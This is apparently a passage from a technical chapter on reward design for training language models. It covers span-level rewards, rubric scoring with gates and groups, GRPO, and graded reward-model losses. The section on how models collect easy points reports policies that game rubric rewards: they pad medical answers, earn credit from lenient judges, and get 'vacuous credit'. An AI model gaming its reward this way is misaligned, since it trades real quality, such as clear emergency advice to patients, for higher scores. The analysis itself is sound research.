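Each kind of error has its own reward model, trained to detect it. For the first two kinds, a unit of text scores +1 if it is free of the error and −1 if it contains it, multiplied by the weight for that kind. Suppose an answer has two sentences, and the weights are 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for truth. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, so it scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Training can then discourage the first sentence without discouraging the second. The third reward model scores the whole answer for completeness.

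Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary preference training, using the same group of raters and the small language model T5-large. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, human raters found the answers from span-level training more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, raters preferred the answers from span-level training in 30.5% of cases and those from preference training in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap of about 61 wins to 49, so the experiment supports the method more strongly on specific errors than on overall quality.

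The experiment also showed how readily a policy learns to maximize whatever rewards it is given. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer because the model copied large amounts of text from its source passages. When they removed the reward for factual accuracy, answers became shorter and more relevant but contained many invented facts.

Giving every clean sentence a positive reward can encourage padding. Wu and colleagues used a different rule in a second experiment, which aimed to make the older model GPT-2 less toxic. An automatic toxicity detector, standing in for raters, scored the text after every sentence. If $T_j$ is the toxicity after sentence $j$, then that sentence earned

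$$r_j = T_{j-1} - T_j.$$

If the toxicity score starts at 0 and then goes to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, the three rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. They add up to −0.6, the starting score minus the final score. The intermediate scores cancel, so an extra sentence adds no reward unless it changes the toxicity of the whole text. The rewards show where toxicity rose but leave the ranking of complete texts the same. Training with them reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the model received one reward at the end.

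### Weighted rubrics

A rubric can cover things with no particular location in the text, such as missing advice. HealthBench uses rubrics to test AI systems on 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. Clinicians wrote its roughly 48,000 criteria, and a language model checks each answer against those that apply.

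Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training as well as testing. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from, and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second language model then judged whether the policy's answer met each criterion. In one version of the method, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

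$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ was 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and a pitfall. Leaving the pitfall aside, an answer that covers everything except the recommended dose scores 3.4 out of 4.4, or 0.77, even though the dose is what the question asks for. An answer that gives only the right dose scores 0.23.

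Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the rubric rows all use this single-score version.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
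| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by people and rubrics written by a model with a reference answer gave similar results, and both beat rubrics written by a model alone. Experts may therefore be able to help by supplying good reference answers instead of writing every criterion. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) still involves experts more directly, using their feedback to reward AI agents whose work can't be checked automatically.

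### How the combining rule picks the winner

Suppose one solution has ten steps, each with a score of 0.9, and another has three steps, each with a score of 0.7.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.9 | Three steps at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 9.0 | 2.1 |

The two solutions have almost the same product, but the longer one has a clearly higher minimum. If errors in the steps are independent, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But if all ten scores reflect the same doubt, such as whether an opening assumption holds, the product counts that doubt ten times. The minimum avoids this, but it rises only when the weakest step improves. The sum is a poor choice because it rises with each additional step.

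Switching from the product of the step scores to the minimum lowered Lightman and colleagues' result only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.6%. But that test used finished solutions, whereas a policy in training can change how it writes. Using the product rewards the policy for merging two steps into one if the merged step's score is higher than the two separate scores multiplied together.

The usual weighted sum of rubric items can let minor items outweigh the main one. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and only the first item is essential. An answer that meets every item except the essential one scores 6 out of 11, while an answer that meets only the essential one scores 5. Meeting the item worth 1 as well would only bring the second answer level with the first.

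Giving the essential item more weight would help. If its weight is $e$ and the total is $W$, an answer that meets it scores at least $e/W$, and an answer that misses it can score up to $(W - e)/W$. To guarantee that the first answer scores higher, $e$ must be more than half of $W$. Two items can't both have more than half the weight, so a rubric with several essential items needs another rule.

### Gates, caps and groups

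Gating makes the rest of the score depend on the essential items. The strictest gate gives zero to an answer that fails any of them, while a softer gate caps that answer's score. The table applies both gates to the rubric above, with an arbitrary cap of 0.3.

| Items the answer meets | Weighted sum | Zero gate | Cap at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Essential item only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
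| Everything except the essential item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Only the item worth 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

With any cap below 5/11, every answer that meets the essential item scores higher than every answer that doesn't. A better failing answer can still score higher than a worse one, whereas under the zero gate all failing answers score the same. This difference matters early in training, when the policy may produce only failing answers.

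Most of the recent gates set some or all of the score to zero. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted score by zero if an answer breaks any rule against known tricks. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, gives partial credit for desirable features but withdraws it if the answer falls into a listed pitfall. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, is less drastic because it gives a penalty score only to the rubric dimension containing the strict rule that the agent broke.

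In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the judge give 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that call for judgement. An answer gets zero overall if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Otherwise it keeps its weighted sum.

Their method also stretches the scores of competing answers before applying the gate, so that small differences count. This makes the gate stricter than it looks. If three answers score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 on a criterion and the threshold for success is 0.5, the method converts these scores to 1, 0.75 and 0.5. An answer that gets 0.91 on two essential criteria can then receive zero because the competing answers scored slightly higher.

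A developer can also group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes this for medical advice, with groups that follow the stages of a consultation. To earn a group's weight, the answer must also avoid a named failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a group of three criteria has total weight $w$, awarded only if all three are met, and the policy meets them independently with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The expected reward is $w p_1 p_2 p_3$, so it rises with $p_1$ at a rate of $w p_2 p_3$. If the policy makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time and meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time, this rate is $0.81w$ for the decision and only $0.18w$ for each easy criterion. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, it would be $0.33w$ for all three. But if two of the three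 criteria are hard, at 20% each, the rate for either of them is only $0.18w$. Large groups of hard criteria can therefore bring back the problem that partial credit was meant to solve.

### Why partial credit helps

Partial credit is especially useful with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training algorithm in most of these rubric experiments. GRPO draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The result is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an answer is than the policy's average answer to that prompt:

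$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the group's average, and GRPO has no signal for changing the policy. Suppose the policy fully succeeds 1% of the time and GRPO draws eight answers. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so the policy learns nothing from most groups. With partial credit, one failed answer can score 0.4 and another 0.2, and the policy can learn from the difference.

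Separate criteria can also make the reward less noisy. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that when criteria have equal weight and the judge's errors on them are independent, the errors partly average out. With nine criteria, the typical error in the overall score is a third of the typical error on a single criterion. The errors don't average out if the judge makes the same mistake on every criterion, for instance by giving credit whenever an answer mentions the right topic.

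Experiments have found modest benefits from partial credit. Yu, Wang and colleagues compared their rubric rewards with pass-or-fail rewards on three sets of visual questions. The rubric rewards raised average scores on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. Their method also changed how the judge checked answers, so partial credit may not account for the whole gain. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, full rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 37.2%, and rubrics with only essential criteria led to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score to 38.8%, so their choice of weights didn't help.

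However, HealthBench also awards points for each criterion an answer meets, so training on full checklists should raise its score. A higher score may not mean that patients would get better advice.

### How models collect the easy points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by measuring medical answers in two ways. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept those criteria out of training. A language model scored the answers on both measures, and the figures below are for a policy with 4 billion parameters.

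| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with named failures | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

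Training on the weighted sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length alone didn't explain the drop, because limiting the policy to shorter answers cut their length by 42% but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

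The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The table also shows that partial credit needn't cause the collapse. In the last three rows, which use the same rewritten criteria, giving each group of criteria one of four levels of credit worked about as well as giving it all or nothing. Putting every criterion into a single all-or-nothing group led to similar appropriateness but lower coverage, and in about two thirds of the GRPO groups every answer then got the same reward. The damage came mainly from scoring small items separately and adding up the scores.

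A lenient judge makes easy points even easier to earn. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained some policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training iterations, they measured what share of the credits a policy had just begun to receive were unanimously rejected by a panel of three more capable models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

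About a third of the unearned credits came from criteria with more than one requirement. If a criterion calls for rest and a doctor's visit within a day, the judge might give full credit to an answer that recommends only rest. Splitting the criterion in two would make it easier to judge, but under a weighted sum the policy could earn half the points by meeting only the easier requirement. A developer can avoid both problems by having the judge check each requirement separately and having a program award the points only if all of them are met.

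Judges also give high scores to empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". The paper's remedy includes revising the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out criteria at random.

Even a good judge can't give credit for qualities that the rubric omits. With their stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel preferred the trained policy when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when judging overall quality without one. They attribute this to rubrics that omit important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, since grouping the same criteria without rewording them restored about a third of the lost appropriateness. Both explanations probably hold, because even the best grouped reward left appropriateness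 17 points below the untrained model's.

The damage also depends on the task. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers couldn't fully explain this gain, but they suggest that those policies may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

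## Fitting a reward model to graded judgements

A formula can turn rubric results into a reward. When people grade whole answers or compare them, a reward model usually has to learn from their judgements first, and its loss function determines how much each judgement counts. Some developers discard much of the detail at this stage. Meta's raters for the Llama 3 models rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale. But according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same label and left out all pairs with weaker labels.

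### Regression on ratings

Pointwise ratings are the simplest case. If a rater gives an answer the score $s$, the reward model can minimise the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2.$$

The push on the predicted score is $2(s - r)$, which shrinks as the prediction approaches the rating and is zero when they match. Suppose the reward model predicts scores of 4 and 3 for two answers that the rater scored 5 and 2. The first prediction gets a push of 2 and the second a push of −2, so the difference between the predictions widens from 1 to 3 and then stays there.

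Regression keeps scores on the raters' scale, so each score can be interpreted without comparing it with others. Wang and colleagues used regression to train a reward model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, stored as 0 to 4, and its predictions mostly stayed within that range. A developer could use it to keep every answer that scores above 3. The best Bradley–Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained gave the RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Such a model can pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but it can't show whether any of them is good.

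Regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not intend. It also does not correct for how strictly each rater grades.

### Adding strength to a comparison

For comparisons, let $d$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$, and its gradient pushes $d$ up with strength $1 - \sigma(d)$. Suppose $d$ is 1 and a rater has called the chosen answer "significantly better", the strongest label on the scale. The plain loss ignores the strength of the label, and the push is 0.27.

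Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(d - m).$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the push at $d = 1$ is $1 - \sigma(1 - 3)$, or 0.88. This margin moves the curve three units to the right, so the push falls to 0.5 only when $d$ reaches 3.

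Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(d).$$

HelpSteer2-Preference used weights of 3, 2 and 1, with 3 for its top label, "much better". At $d = 1$, a weight of 3 gives a push of 3 × 0.27, or 0.81. This has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training batch.

A soft label turns the strength into a probability $p$ that the chosen answer is better:

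$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-d).$$

Afsharrad and colleagues attribute one such scheme to Gunter and colleagues (2024) and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for the four strengths. The push is $p - \sigma(d)$, which is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22 for the strongest label at $d = 1$.

The table follows the same "significantly better" label as the difference grows.

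| Score difference | Plain | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Only the soft label has a finite target. Its push reaches zero when $\sigma(d) = p$, which happens at

$$d = \log \frac{p}{1 - p},$$

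or 2.94 for a label of 0.95. Beyond that point the push is negative and brings the scores back together. The targets for the weaker labels are 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so at a difference of 1, a "negligibly better" label already narrows the gap. The plain, margin and scaled losses keep pushing at any difference, though ever more weakly. A margin of 3 therefore doesn't tell the model to put the scores 3 apart. It tells the model that 3 is still rather close.

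Wang and colleagues object to the margin loss because it can be high even when the model has ranked a pair correctly. If the model scores the better answer 1 point higher and the margin is 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the worse answer 3 points higher, the scaled loss is the larger of the two, at 9.15 compared with 6.00. They also expect the scaled loss to be less affected by rater error, because raters are more likely to pick the wrong answer when the two are close in quality, and the scaled loss gives slight preferences the least weight.

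The weights matter most when judgements conflict. Suppose two raters call answer A slightly better, a third calls answer B much better, and the developer trains on each judgement separately. Under the plain loss, the best fit scores A above B by log 2, or 0.69. Under the scaled loss, A has a total weight of 2 and B has 3, so the best-fitting difference is log(2/3), or −0.41, which puts B ahead. A developer who adopts the scaled loss is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, whose judgement counts more, because one strong opinion can outvote two mild ones.

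The names of these losses can also mislead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", based on the earlier reward model INF-ORM, that uses the values 10, 3 and 1. In its formula these values multiply the loss, so this is the scaled loss with steeper weights. At a score difference of 1, the gradient for the top label has a magnitude of 2.69. With a margin of 10 inside the logistic function, the magnitude would be 0.9999, and it would still be 0.5 at a difference of 10.

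### Learning where the levels lie

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses don't determine whether "significantly better" should be worth 3, 10 or 0.95. Developers choose the numbers, and have to choose again if the scale changes. Afsharrad and colleagues also object that the usual losses don't model how a rater arrives at a label. For example, if two answers have equal scores, a loss with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 implies probabilities of 0.05, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50 for the four labels that favour the first answer. The four labels that favour the second get the same probabilities, so the total is 1.87 instead of 1.

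Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the line of possible score differences, and each label owns the stretch between two of them. A rater perceives the difference with some noise and reports the stretch in which it seems to fall. For a label whose stretch runs from $a$ to $b$,

$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d).$$

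Training maximises the probability of the labels that raters gave, and it adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model.

Suppose a seven-level scale has thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the score difference is again 1. "Slightly better" covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5, so its probability is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. If $d$ is the score difference and $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper thresholds of the chosen level, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $d$ simplifies to $\sigma(a - d) + \sigma(b - d) - 1$.

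| Label | Range of differences | Probability at a difference of 1 | Push if the rater gives this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | Below −2.5 | 0.03 | −0.97 |
| Worse | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.05 | −0.89 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 | −0.74 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.44 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Better | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Significantly better | Above 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

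For the labels in the middle, the loss is lowest when the reward difference $d$ is at the centre of the label's interval, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 2 for "better". The top label's interval has no upper edge, so its loss, $-\log \sigma(d - 2.5)$, keeps falling as $d$ grows. This is exactly the margin loss with a margin of 2.5. In effect, the margin loss sets only a minimum difference for each label, while ordinal regression also sets a maximum for the weaker ones.

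Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an all-threshold loss, which adds up a logistic loss for each threshold, depending on whether the difference is on the correct side of it. It doesn't assume a probability model. A larger mistake crosses more thresholds, so the loss is larger. In the example, the top label means the difference should be above all six thresholds, and the combined push is 2.11.

#### Why the thresholds need a penalty

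If the reward model has put every training pair in the right stretch, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss further. In the pair above, the difference is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5, and the correct label has a probability of 0.24. Multiplying everything by 4 gives a difference of 4 between thresholds at 2 and 6, and raises the probability to 0.76. Multiplying the original numbers by 10 raises it to 0.99. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, but the loss can approach zero as the numbers grow, so no finite solution is best.

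A pair whose score difference falls in the wrong stretch would limit this, because its loss grows with the multiplier. But a large network can fit nearly all its training pairs, and when Afsharrad and colleagues trained without a penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout the run, the outer ones most. They therefore added $\lambda \sum \zeta^2$ to the loss, where the $\zeta$ are the thresholds and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. It also limits the scores, because the score differences have to fit between the thresholds.

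The method still requires some tuning. Values of $\lambda$ below 0.1 made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded checkpoints saved during a jump because the scores were unreliable.

#### What symmetric thresholds assume

A developer can learn all six thresholds separately or force them into symmetric pairs, such as −1.5 and 1.5. Pairing them this way assumes that swapping the two answers would reverse the rater's label without changing its strength. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, under the model's other assumptions, labels with this property require symmetric thresholds.

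Real raters may not behave this way. If they favour whichever answer they read second, they need a smaller difference to call it slightly better. Separate thresholds can account for that bias, whereas symmetric ones let it distort the scores. In the experiments, however, symmetric thresholds gave the better average in 10 of 12 settings. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric, but the result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The benchmarks test only which answer gets the higher score, and separate thresholds let a model fit the labels by shifting the thresholds instead of improving its scores.

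### What "slightly better" means as a probability

Soft labels avoid thresholds but need a different assumption. According to Liu and colleagues, the average label for a pair must equal the share of people who would prefer the first answer. They compare this to a 1907 study by Francis Galton in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied, but their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox's actual weight.

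If the assumption holds, finer labels give the same result on average with less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A.

- With two labels, 0 and 1, a rater gives 1 with probability 0.8. The variance is 0.16.
- With a tie option worth 0.5, raters can produce the same average by giving 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The variance is 0.06.
- With labels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they can give 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The variance is 0.01.

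The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so all three schemes have the same expected loss and best reward model. They differ in how much error a limited sample can introduce into training. Liu and colleagues prove that Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with plain ones. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new pairs.

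The assumption itself is much less secure. A rater who says "slightly better" is normally describing the size of a difference, not the share of people who would prefer the answer. Everyone might agree that a summary with one fewer typo is slightly better. The right probability is then close to 1, but a soft label of 0.75 trains the model as if a quarter of people disagreed. Conversely, people might split evenly on a political question, with everyone on each side calling their favourite much better. Liu and colleagues recommend changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. That would make the label fit the loss, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

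Their experiments don't test whether raters can do this. The researchers took probabilities from a reward model with 27 billion parameters and drew labels from them in a way that satisfied the assumption. They then trained two small models on the labels, with five runs for each condition. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels used in training | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
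|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level, the tie. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the label schemes were within about half a point of each other. These results are from 2024, on models that were small for the time. They show how much graded labels can help when the labels are right on average.

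### Whether to keep the ties

A tie is a soft label of 0.5, so its push is $0.5 - \sigma(d)$, which always moves the two scores towards each other. Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and the loss against the large model's probabilities. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69.

| Share of tied pairs | Llama accuracy | Llama loss | Gemma accuracy | Gemma loss |
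|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties improve reward learning. The effect on RewardBench accuracy is small and inconsistent, and several of the differences are within the variation between runs. The effect on the loss is large. Without ties, the Gemma model ranked most pairs correctly, but its probabilities were far worse than a constant guess of 50%, because nothing had stopped its score differences from growing. Making a quarter of the data ties fixed most of this. If all the data are ties, the model can give every answer the same score and learns no ranking.

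Another option is to give ties their own probability. The Rao–Kupper model from 1967 does this with one extra number, $\lambda \geq 1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \lambda e^{r_2}}.$$

The same formula with the answers swapped gives the chance of preferring the second, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If $\lambda$ is 1, there are no ties. If it is 1.65, two answers with equal scores tie 24% of the time. Liu and colleagues reject this model because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties and a five-level version would have three parameters like $\lambda$ to tune. But dividing the fraction's numerator and denominator by $e^{r_1}$ gives $\sigma(d - \log \lambda)$, which is ordinal regression on a three-level scale with symmetric thresholds at plus and minus $\log \lambda$. Afsharrad and colleagues learn those thresholds during training, which answers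 most of the objection about tuning.

### How the losses compare in practice

Wang and colleagues had both ratings and graded comparisons for the same answers, so they could compare regression with the Bradley–Terry losses fairly. They started from Llama 3.1 70B. The model trained by regression on helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench. They trained two models with each Bradley–Terry loss, one starting from the original language model and one from the regression model.

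| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When training started from the language model, the scaled loss did about as well as regression, and the margin loss did no better than ignoring the strengths. Starting from the regression model helped every loss, but only the scaled loss improved on that model's score of 93.0. Regression that started from the scaled model reached only 92.2, probably because the scaled model's scores were initially so far from the 0-to-4 range. Wang and colleagues raised their best result to 94.1 by moving the model's weights further in the direction that the scaled training had moved them.

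The gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues picked each model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score, so RewardBench is a less independent test. The choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When they kept the comparisons on which raters differed widely, the scaled model fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every rater's answer instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. When they replaced the comparisons with differences between the HelpSteer2 ratings, it scored 92.9. They also trained models to write a justification before naming the better answer. These scored 88.1 at best, while a version that gave only the verdict scored 90.0.

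Afsharrad and colleagues ran a wider comparison in 2026. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr families) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which both check whether a reward model ranks pairs correctly. The table gives the simple average of their results over all 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark.

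| Method | Average accuracy | Settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin loss | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal regression, separate thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

They write that their ordinal methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines". The symmetric version has the best record, but the other two ordinal methods did worse on average than the scaled and margin losses. Three of the seven wins were by less than a point, and each result comes from a single random seed. In its worst setting, Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench, the symmetric method scored 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for soft labels. Most of the advantage that Wang and colleagues had found for the scaled loss over the margin loss also disappeared.

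The main tables leave out the plain loss, so they can't show whether using the strengths helps at all. One separate comparison includes it, but only for one model and one dataset. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 wrongly ranked 433 pairs on RewardBench with the plain loss and 282 with symmetric ordinal regression, a reduction of 35%.

In the same comparison, the average margin of error, which is how far the wrong answer's score was above the right one's, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues present the drop as evidence that the ordinal model makes its mistakes with low confidence. But the penalty on the thresholds keeps all of that model's scores in a narrow range, and dividing every score by five would shrink the error margins by the same factor without changing any ranking. A fair comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical score gap on pairs it ranks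 correctly.

#### Can the model predict the strength of a preference?

An ordinal regression model that has learned what the levels mean should be able to predict labels as well as rankings. Afsharrad and colleagues say that their model predicts the exact level about 55% of the time on HelpSteer3 validation data and comes within one level about 85% of the time. A model trained on HelpSteer2 got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one level on the 448 pairs in that dataset's held-out set. Its scores on its own training pairs were 60.2% and 95.7%, so much of what it had learned about strength of preference didn't carry over to new pairs.

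A simple baseline for these numbers is to answer "about equal" every time. Wang and colleagues' validation set has 352 pairs after they removed the ties, which implies 96 ties among the original 448. The baseline would therefore be right on 21% of pairs and, going by the spread of labels in the whole dataset, within one level on about 55%. The ordinal model beats both figures, but by less than its raw scores might suggest.

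Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the thresholds have to be learned together with the scores. They froze reward models that had been trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, then fitted thresholds to their score differences. On the held-out set these models got 11% to 16% of levels exactly right and 37% to 49% within one level. They conclude that fitting thresholds afterwards can't recover the information about strength. But calling everything a tie would have done better, so something else had probably gone wrong, possibly overfitting. The frozen models had trained for five passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass made Bradley–Terry models overfit. A model that has memorised its training pairs will put their scores far apart, and thresholds fitted to those gaps won't suit new pairs.

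The method tolerated some kinds of bad labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one level, even for the whole dataset, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. When they replaced a quarter of the labels at random, performance matched the clean result. Learned thresholds can adjust for a habit that all the raters share, such as reserving the top label for extreme cases, but not for differences between raters, because the same thresholds apply to everyone.

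### From a better reward model to a better policy

RewardBench and RM-Bench check only which of two answers scores higher, while the policy learns from the sizes of the scores. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. Both models rank every pair the same way, so they would get the same result on these benchmarks. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, turns the first set of scores into advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the second into −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. The policy learns to avoid the middle answer with the second set, but gets no push toward or away from it with the first. The spread of the scores can also affect how fast a policy learns. Graded losses differ mainly in how they space the scores, so a benchmark that checks only rankings could miss both their benefits and their faults.

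Neither Afsharrad and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report training a policy with their reward models. Wang and colleagues did train policies, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B. Four of these used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It replaces the score $r(x, y)$ in the loss with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

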